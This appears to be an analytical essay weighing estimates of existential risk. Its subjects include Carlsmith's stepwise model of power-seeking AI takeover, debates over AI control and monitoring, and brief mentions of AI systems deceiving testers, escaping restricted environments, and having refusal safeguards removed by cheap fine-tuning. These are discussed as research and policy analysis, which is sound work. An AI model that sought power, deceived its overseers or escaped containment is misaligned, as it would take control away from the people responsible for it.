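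According to the summary in Wiblin (2026), Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038 as of July 2026. He defines this as a system that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. His book gave roughly even odds that AI more intelligent than humanity would arrive within a century. The definitions differ, but if the chance of arrival by 2120 is now 90% and the conditional risk is still 20%, the AI entry in his 2020 table would become 18% and the total would rise to about 25%. Ord has not published that revision, so the 2020 table remains his last full set of numbers, and he may now think the conditional risk is lower.

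Ord has given at least one reason for lowering his estimate. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a transcript of the same interview, he recalls Yudkowsky's older picture of a program that rewrites itself a thousand times in a day while nobody can intervene. Companies now expect AI to take over their research gradually. People can watch this happen, and the systems have already read an enormous amount about what humans value. Ord thinks this looks "somewhat safer". He thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion in ability, though he finds the possibility credible.

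He still worries about what a faster pace would do. Work on AI's abilities might speed up more than work on controlling it. A system with bad aims might pass them on to the successors it helps build. The public might miss out on intermediate systems whose failures it could have learned from. The leading company could pull so far ahead that the winner would take everything, which would encourage all the companies to race.

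His hope rests partly on agreements that now sound unrealistic. He favours a moratorium on superintelligence and thinks people give up too quickly on finding ways to verify one. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bomber fleets but did not trust each other. They cut the planes in half on the runway and pulled the pieces apart so that the other side's spy planes could see they had been destroyed. Counting bombers is much easier than checking what a data centre is computing, but the example shows that a few hours' thought isn't enough to rule out a deal.

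### More power in more hands

Ord calls the period since the invention of nuclear weapons the "precipice". In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he describes it as a time when the risks people create far exceed the natural ones. The general argument is that technology keeps increasing people's power to destroy, while the laws, treaties and habits that restrain them improve more slowly. This applies to states with large arsenals and, increasingly, to individuals.

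In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) asks how much damage one deranged person or small group could do as technology advances. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with more than 10,000 recruits in the mid-1990s, made chemical and biological weapons, and some of its members were trying to bring about the apocalypse. By one historian's account, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens because it lacked the competence to carry out its plans.

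Suppose that one person in a hundred million would release a virus capable of ending civilization. If a thousand people have the skill to make one, the expected number who are both able and willing is 0.00001. If better tools give ten million people the skill, that number rises to 0.1, even though people are no more malicious than before. These figures are invented, and in reality skill and motive may not be independent. But Ord thinks language models will add to the risk of bioterrorism in the same way unless developers remove the relevant abilities.

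The mathematician John von Neumann made a broader version of the argument in 1955. He thought that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them, and that no general cure exists. He put his hope in a long series of small, correct decisions, and observed that humanity had come through similar tests before. History partly supports him. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power might have expected universal ruin, and would not have foreseen the rule of law or the separation of powers. The argument gives a reason to worry about the trend but doesn't yield a probability, because nobody knows how much faster power is growing than restraint, or how wide the gap can become before it is fatal.

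### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and it has no way of putting a ball back.

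His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its collective problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He describes four types of vulnerability:

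- **Type-1, "easy nukes".** Small groups or individuals can cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines that a nuclear explosion had turned out to need little more than glass, metal and a battery.
- **Type-2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful states can cause devastation and have strong reasons to do it, for instance because whoever attacks first can destroy the enemy's weapons.
- **Type-2b, "worse global warming".** Great numbers of people each gain a little from some activity, and its combined effect is ruinous.
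- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology has a hidden danger, and people cause the disaster by accident. In a real but smaller case, the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 released about 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also sets the threshold for devastation well below existential catastrophe, at the deaths of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade.

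The remedy could also be dangerous. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, governments would need to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack before it happened. If a country could safely strike first, preventing war would require effective global governance. Both measures would make it easier for a tyranny to become permanent, so anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to weigh that existential risk against the one from the weapons.

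The urn is also too simple because the colour of a ball can depend on which balls people have already drawn. Nielsen points out that a missile shield does more good if engineers develop it before the missiles spread, and that a virus that devastates one population may not harm one that is already immune. If defences can come first, humanity has some control over whether a discovery is fatal. He also thinks some discoveries might defeat every defence, and the only protection against those would be not to make them.

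### Danger from obedient machines

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the danger depends on how much destructive power superintelligence would confer, whether a person or the system itself wields it. He considers it a mistake to focus on systems that escape human control, as most arguments about AI risk do, including Yudkowsky's.

He begins with a cultist who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and to help release it. Training systems to refuse such requests would work only if every developer did it, because a system that understands nature well enough to cure diseases also understands how to cause them. Armed forces and some open-source groups would probably want fewer limits. Existing limits can also be cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt's team spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make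 an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

Training on human feedback, an alignment technique, made chatbots polite enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success then set off a race for more powerful systems. Nielsen therefore believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

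Nielsen thinks his critics' best reply is that society will deal with problems as they arise, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, policing dangerous groups and using AI for defence. That approach worked against damage to the ozone layer. He expects it to work for a while with AI too, but to fail if AI's abilities grow faster than institutions can adapt. Experts do miss sudden changes. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

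Nielsen is right that an obedient superintelligence could still be catastrophic, so AI risk can't be dismissed just because a robot rebellion sounds absurd. But his argument depends on there being a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to end humanity or kill over 90% of people, and he concedes that nobody knows of one. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea more plausible than economists do because their training gives them a feeling for how much power is hidden in matter, which may explain the disagreement but doesn't show which side is right.

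His criticism of alignment work goes further than the argument supports, because such work can speed up AI and still lower the total risk if AI takeover is a large enough part of the danger. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord lists AI takeover alongside seizure of power by people, AI-designed bioweapons and a gradual loss of human control. He says he doesn't know which poses the most risk, and that some attempts to deal with one make others worse.

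### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the most detailed estimate for AI takeover alone. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power.

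| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
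| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Much of such a rise could come from the first two steps in the table, since a reader who becomes certain of both and changes nothing else gets 9.9%. The incentives are much less in doubt than they were in 2021, because companies now compete to sell AI agents.

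Laying out the steps makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other estimates but gives the difficulty of building safe systems 5% instead of 40% gets a total of 0.6%. Soares, who reviewed the report, put the total at 77% or more, which requires an average of about 96% for each of the six steps. Carlsmith's average is about 61%, and the gap between the two estimates widens when the steps are multiplied together.

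Critics object that the method makes estimates too low. Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy, citing a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply in this way are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100% and forget how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened.

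An invented example shows how much it can matter to forget that earlier steps are evidence about later ones. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of three dangerous steps has a 90% chance of happening in the hard case and a 10% chance in the easy case. Judged separately, each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The true chance of all three is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%. Multiplying is valid if the probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened. After the first step, the second is 82% likely, because the first is strong evidence that AI is hard to control. Carlsmith stated his probabilities in this conditional form and discussed the danger of getting them wrong. But such probabilities are difficult to estimate, because one has to imagine that several alarming things have already happened and ask what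 one would then believe.

Leaving out other routes to catastrophe has the same effect. Carlsmith's total excludes Nielsen's cultist, a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, and anything after 2070. It is a reasonable estimate of one kind of disaster, but people often quote it as the whole risk from AI.

In a 2022 essay, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, is the outcome that depends on many conditions, including enough time, a technical solution and an organization competent enough to use it. But multiplying the chances of these conditions would then exaggerate the danger. If survival takes six successes and each has a 61% chance, humanity has a 5% chance of surviving, the same chance Carlsmith gave to catastrophe. Rearranging the steps cannot show which outcome requires more things to happen. That depends on how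 AI behaves and how people respond to it.

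## The view that the risk is low

People who think the risk is low focus on the conditions that a catastrophe must meet, whereas Soares focuses on those that humanity must meet to survive. They doubt that any known hazard will meet these conditions, because the disaster would have to reach everyone before any attempt to stop it succeeded. A disaster caused by AI would also have to happen despite institutions' slow adoption of new technology. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, also estimate a much lower risk than Ord does.

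### The last survivors

The world has about eight billion people. A disaster that killed 99.9% of them would leave eight million alive, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. To leave only a thousand, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in eight million. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, because they would be on remote islands, in polar stations, aboard submarines or in well-stocked shelters.

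Many hazards would weaken before they killed everyone. A virus that infects only humans dies out when it runs out of hosts, so a group that stayed isolated for long enough could come out safely. The cold and darkness after a nuclear war would eventually lift, and people with enough stored food could survive until then. A few thousand survivors might not be able to rebuild civilization, but humanity would not be extinct.

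The record of past wars gives some support to this view. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits statistical curves to the share of humanity killed by war each year. Years in which war killed more than about 0.1% of the world's population are so rare that curves fitted to the worst years imply that extinction by war is astronomically unlikely. But the result depends heavily on the type of curve, and some types gave a probability of around 5%, which the author rejects as far too high. Curves based on past wars also can't account for weapons that have never been used.

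The argument from scattered survivors also depends on their fates being largely independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thousand isolated communities each have a 1% chance of escaping some disaster. If their chances are independent, the probability that none escapes is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If they all depend on the same fact, such as whether a microbe can live in soil, that probability could be as high as 99%. This is why the type of hazard matters more than the number of hiding places.

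Isolation protects people from dangers that are temporary and don't seek them out. It would do much less against a hostile superintelligence that searched for survivors, or against mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize these bacteria, and they might persist in the environment indefinitely. The median estimates in the 2008 Oxford survey fit this distinction. For natural pandemics, the median probability of extinction was far lower than that of a billion deaths, but for superintelligent AI it was not. The difficulty of killing everyone is therefore a strong reason to give low figures for extinction by war or natural disease, but a weak one for AI. It isn't a reason to think lock-in unlikely, because most people could survive that.

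### Reacting to early harm

A danger that starts small gives people a chance to stop it. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, American steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and clothing manufacturers competed by neglecting safety. In each case, regulation ended this kind of competition by making companies bear more of the cost of accidents.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give these examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, known for its caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise, a more aggressive rival, had its licence revoked and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause both failures.

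The early internet is a harder case because attackers briefly had the advantage, and fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that defenders recovered without restricting access to computers. The defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and used automated tools that had long been able to find far more flaws than any human could.

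But reactions come late when people can't agree on what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the example of social media, where researchers still dispute how much damage recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. Reactions can also come late when a danger grows quickly. If infections double every three days, a month's delay means about a thousand times as many cases.

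The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* uses Covid-19 to argue against waiting for proof of a risk before preparing for it. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated the virus's growth and expected a pandemic. The other pointed out that the world seldom changes quickly and thought the worst scenarios unlikely, even if its members couldn't say exactly why. People who waited for proof that the virus would spread as easily outside China lost the time in which preparation would have helped most.

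Societies have often reacted in time to hazards that injured people visibly and repeatedly. That is good evidence about how they will handle industrial accidents, but we can infer little from it about how they would handle a virus designed to spread before anyone notices it, or an AI system that behaves well until it can overpower humans.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-known case against the idea that AI will soon escape human control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. This is their median expectation for AI, and they decline to give a probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they had already argued against basing policy on such numbers. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, as an insurer does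 with car accidents, or calculate it from a precise model, as a poker player does with the odds of a hand.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, and both from the slow process of people and organizations changing how they work. Electricity hardly affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Software can reach a billion devices in a day, but people still have to find uses for it. By one estimate, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

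The danger of real-world errors slows AI's progress further. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself in hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and feedback, but it took more than two decades because developers had to avoid crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of AI's benefits and harms to come from its use in the world, so they see many opportunities to test, restrict or withdraw a system.

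Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Organizations can limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some AI systems already behave deceptively, but regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, and better AI helps them detect deception.

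Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Asteroid 2024 YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but later measurements ruled that out. The AI Futures Project replies that hidden facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could also settle whether a nuclear war will happen, yet Narayanan and Kapoor don't call nuclear war speculative. The reply is right that not knowing whether a risk is zero is no reason to treat it as zero.

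AI's abilities have risen very fast since the essay appeared, so the case for low risk now has to rest on slow diffusion and sound institutions instead of on what AI can't do. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from May 2026, argues that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. AI systems have since become roughly as good as teams of professional forecasters. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said he thought AI was nowhere near making the creative leaps of great science. AI proved several famous mathematical conjectures that autumn, which makes his view harder to maintain.

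In light of newer evidence, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They think human and organizational change will set the pace. They still see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Narayanan and colleagues also found that AI agents' reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose dramatically. Their measures included whether an agent succeeds every time at a task it can do and whether it can detect its own failures. An unreliable agent is harder to put in charge of anything important, though it can still do damage.

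The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users of AI matter more than average users. Hospitals may take years to approve a system for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change.

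Narayanan argues that AI able to improve itself would still face obstacles outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for example, may need 10–15 years of trials on thousands of people. He says his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. The strength of his argument depends largely on whether taking power would require the same slow experiments as curing a disease. Some steps, such as breaking into a computer network, clearly would not require them.

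The thesis also offers only limited reassurance about people who want to cause harm. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that an attacker need not wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their case that catastrophic misuse is unlikely depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. To guard against biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill. They concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have done too little. Their 2025 essay left out military AI, which they said needed a separate analysis.

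Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis partly as a recommendation, and the low risk depends on people following it. Narayanan says that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian, whether or not the systems were aligned. He thinks preventing such a world will take hard political work.

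### Predictions that failed

People have repeatedly predicted disasters that did not happen. Halley's Comet caused a scare in 1910. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) reports that Yudkowsky's greatest fear in 1999 was a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected by 2015. More recently, many people warned that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that the danger had not materialized by September 2025.

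They also give an example that helps explain such failures, which can happen even when a forecaster is right about the technology. In 2021 Kokotajlo described in detail what he expected AI to be like by 2026. His technical predictions proved very accurate, but most of his predictions about AI's effects on society did not, as he later acknowledged.

Failures count most against forecasts that were confident and had a date. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is a reason to trust his later judgement less, though not to ignore his arguments. Ord's estimate of one in six is much harder to test. If the risk is constant, it implies about a 98% chance of getting through any decade safely, so one safe decade is almost no evidence for or against it. A long series of failed forecasts wouldn't justify a negligible estimate either. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary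 success and one imaginary failure to the record. After a hundred false alarms, it gives the next alarm about a 1% chance of being real.

### The optimizer's curse

The blogger titotal offers a more systematic reason to expect exaggerated fears, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. When someone estimates many quantities and picks the largest estimate, it will usually be too high, even if they are no more likely to overestimate than to underestimate.

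Ranking threats by their estimated risk tends to put overestimated ones at the top. Suppose that threat A has a 0.25% chance of ending humanity and threat B has a 1% chance. A researcher estimates B almost correctly, at 1.1%, but overestimates A eightfold, at 2%. A now tops the list because of the error. If the researcher had underestimated A instead, it would have ranked below B.

titotal simulated a researcher who assesses 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law, a pattern in which large values are much rarer than small ones. With an exponent of 2 and a minimum probability *m* of one in ten million, the chance that a threat's true probability exceeds *x* is *m*/*x*. A threat at least ten times as dangerous as another is thus ten times rarer. The researcher's estimate is

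estimate = true probability × 10^(2*z*)

where *z* is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 68% of estimates then fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, above or below. Any estimate over 100% counts as 100%.

Over several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run, the researcher put the top threat at 6.64% when its true probability was 0.00002%.

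The size of this result follows from the assumptions. Among 100 threats, the most dangerous is typically about 100 times worse than the minimum. But the largest of 100 random values of *z* is usually about 2.5, which produces an overestimate by a factor of 10^5, or 100,000. Because the errors vary so much more than the true dangers, the researcher's ranking of threats mostly reflects random error.

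titotal then varied the assumptions, with these approximate results:

| Settings | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Default: 100 threats, exponent 2, typical error of two orders of magnitude | 60,000-fold |
| Only 10 threats | 1,000-fold |
| 1,000 threats | 1,000,000-fold |
| Typical error of one order of magnitude | Several hundredfold |
| Researcher underestimates every threat by an average factor of 1,000 | Tenfold or more |
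| Exponent 1.5, typical error of 1.5 orders of magnitude | Over 100-fold |
| 1,000 threats, exponent 3, typical error of three orders of magnitude | A trillionfold |

Smaller errors therefore greatly shrink the effect without removing it. It can disappear, or turn into an underestimate, when several favourable changes coincide, such as few threats, smaller errors, widely spread true probabilities and a strong bias against predicting doom. A single extreme change could also remove most or all of it, such as a researcher underestimating the average threat by a factor of a million or more.

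Nobody knows how large the errors in risk estimates are. titotal based their assumed size on the spread of experts' answers, which can be enormous. In one survey that titotal describes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. But the spread between people doesn't measure how wrong any particular estimate is. A commenter, dan.pandori, argued that titotal's assumed errors were probably too large and the assumed range of true dangers much too narrow, and that combining many people's estimates reduces random error. Combining estimates does reduce random error, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. In response, titotal ran the version with exponent 1.5 and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold, enough to reduce Ord's 10%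 for AI to less than 0.1%.

The more serious problem is the range of true probabilities the model allows. Under the default settings, the chance that a given threat has a true probability above 1% is 1 in 100,000, and the chance that any of 100 threats does is about 1 in 1,000. Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model is built on the assumption that highly probable threats hardly exist. titotal says that the minimum probability doesn't affect the size of the overestimate, but this holds only while every threat is very unlikely. A threat with a true probability above 1 in 60,000 can't be overestimated by a factor of 60,000, because the estimate would exceed 100%. The model can't be used to show that AI risk is tiny, because its answer depends on assuming that nearly all such risks are tiny.

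A forecaster who has already allowed for error also needs less correction, or none. Suppose that true dangers and errors both follow bell curves when measured in orders of magnitude, with standard deviations *s* and *e*. The best estimate keeps only a fraction *w* of the distance between the raw estimate and the average threat:

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

In titotal's default model, *s* is about 0.43 and *e* is 2, so *w* is about 0.045. A forecaster should then treat a threat that seems 100,000 times worse than average as less than twice as bad as average, which reduces the estimate by a factor of roughly 60,000. If *s* were 2 and *e* were 1, *w* would be 0.8 and the estimate would shrink only tenfold. Once a forecaster has made the right correction, choosing the highest estimate adds no further bias on average.

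titotal found no sign that people who estimate existential risks make such a correction explicitly. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, did so when it cut its estimate of the benefits of deworming by a factor of about eight, because it relied heavily on one trial. Someone might informally reduce a 20% estimate to 5% out of caution, but titotal doubts that this would be the right amount. The difficulty is that nobody knows the right amount. A charity evaluator can compare a surprising result with many similar programmes, whereas nobody has a record of true extinction probabilities from which to calculate *s*.

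The curse can also make speculative threats look more dangerous than well-understood ones. In a simulation, titotal compared 50 well-understood threats, whose estimates were typically off by a factor of 10, with 50 speculative ones, whose estimates were typically off by a factor of 100. The true dangers of both groups came from the same distribution. In the median case, the top-ranked speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top-ranked well-understood one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord rates AI as 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. titotal concludes that if Ord thinks his AI estimate is much less certain than his nuclear one, he could reasonably rank nuclear war higher after correcting for the curse. This holds only if Ord had no prior reason to expect AI to be more dangerous.

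AI may not have become the top-ranked threat through a process like this. titotal accepts that the curse doesn't apply when someone picks a single threat without comparing it with others, but thinks people are asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because earlier thinkers had already ranked it highly. titotal also thinks Yudkowsky's early judgement spread through a close-knit community whose members influenced one another. Jack_S replied that researchers from different backgrounds, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, came to worry because they found the arguments convincing. Their agreement doesn't settle the matter, because they could all have been persuaded by the same mistaken argument.

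Evidence that arrived after people had singled out AI is a better test. The curse concerns the errors that put a threat at the top of the list, and later observations don't contain those errors. If an AI system deceives its testers or breaks out of a restricted environment, that is new evidence about the hazard. titotal rightly answers that no such observation directly measures the chance of extinction. But these observations can still show whether some steps towards a catastrophe are as unlikely as the model assumes.

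## What humanity's survival so far can show

*Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions, ice ages and disease. That record puts an upper limit on our estimate of the risk from natural hazards, including those nobody has discovered. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, which have existed for some eighty years, and hardly any evidence about technologies that are new or still to come.

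### The limit on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out which extinction rates are compatible with so long a run. They assumed that the yearly risk from all natural causes together, *μ*, has stayed the same. The chance of surviving *t* years is then

e^(−*μt*)

If the yearly risk were one in a thousand, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−200), which is practically zero. To find the highest rate worth taking seriously, one decides how much luck to allow and solves for *μ*. Allowing luck of one in a million gives

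e^(−200,000*μ*) = 10^(−6)

200,000*μ* = 13.8

*μ* = 0.000069

This is a yearly risk of roughly one in 14,000. At any higher rate, humanity would have had less than a one in a million chance of getting this far. Allowing luck of only one in ten gives 200,000*μ* = 2.3, or a yearly risk of about one in 87,000. Longer records give tighter bounds:

| Record starts with | Years | Yearly risk at which survival had one-in-a-million odds | Yearly risk at which survival had one-in-ten odds | The one-in-ten bound, per century |
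|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

A genus can survive while its species die out, as *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* did, so the two-million-year record of *Homo* is less relevant than it looks. But fossils of those relatives lead to a similar estimate, since the median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, which implies a yearly extinction risk of about one in 900,000 if the risk was constant. Our own lineage probably drove some of these species to extinction.

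Supervolcanoes are the hardest case to reconcile with the bounds. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years, so they can't usually wipe out humanity. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, may have cut the human population severely, though researchers dispute this. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

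Ord's estimates for natural hazards add up to about 0.02% per century, well below the upper bound implied by humanity's 200,000 years of survival. Even the most cautious bound, one in 14,000 a year, is only 0.7% per century. Anyone who puts the total risk at 10% or more must therefore expect nearly all of it to come from things people do.

The calculation covers only hazards that have stayed the same or become less dangerous. But air travel can now spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a country might mistake a small asteroid's impact for a nuclear attack. The bound is still useful for such hazards, because anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also claim that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be.

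### Eighty years with nuclear weapons

Applied to the period since 1945, the same method rules out very little. With a 2.8% yearly risk of extinction, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving eighty years, and that yearly risk compounds to a 94% chance of extinction over a century. The record is more informative about nuclear war, which would be more likely than extinction, but the estimated risk still depends on how likely one thought nuclear war was before considering the record.

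Laplace's rule, with its imaginary success and failure, gives

(0 + 1) / (80 + 2) = 1/82, or about 1.2% a year

The rule follows from assuming, before any evidence, that every yearly risk between 0 and 100% is equally likely. On that assumption, the chance of war in the very first year is 50%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule therefore tends to overestimate events that have never happened, and recommends a lower starting figure based on similar cases or common sense. Adding more imaginary years of peace lowers the starting figure:

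| Chance of war in the first year, before any evidence | Chance next year, after 80 years of peace | Chance over the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 82 (1.2%) | 55% |
| 1 in 21 | 1 in 101 (1.0%) | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 180 (0.6%) | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,080 (0.1%) | 8% |

Eighty years of peace are enough to make two people's estimates of the risk similar, even if one started at one in two and the other at one in 21. The same eighty years hardly change the estimate of someone who started at one in 1,000, and we can't tell from the record whose starting estimate was right.

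The last column is lower than simple compounding would give. A fixed yearly risk of 1.2% would mean a 71% chance of war within a century, but we don't know the true rate, and each further year of peace would be evidence that it is low. A comment under *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* adds that the underlying risk won't stay the same over long periods.

The world has also seen one nuclear war, if the American bombing of Japan counts. The research group Rethink Priorities (2019) calculated that one wartime use in 74 years implies a yearly risk of about 1.4%, but distrusted the figure because in 1945 no other country could retaliate.

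### How close the peaceful years came

Counting wars and peaceful years doesn't show how close some of the peaceful years came to war. The American engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year to the toss of a coin that sometimes teeters on its edge before landing on peace. He recommends a method from industries such as nuclear power, in which analysts break an accident into steps and study how often each step occurs. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, for example, but engineers could have found the danger by counting burst tyres. The aircraft's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal crash, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured and the leaking fuel caught fire.

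The world came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain believed that a world war might have begun and ordered the torpedo armed, but another officer persuaded him not to use it. The same day, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to protect it were armed only with nuclear missiles. Over Cuba, a Soviet missile shot down another spy plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack the launch site if that happened, but he decided not to.

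Kennedy and nearly all his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. None of them knew that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion.

Participants in the decisions disagreed widely about the danger. Douglas Dillon, one of Kennedy's advisers, recalled that the group saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, though a war over Cuba might not have become nuclear. The lower estimates deserve less trust if they rested on what Americans knew in 1962, because the details of the torpedo and the battlefield weapons became public only decades later.

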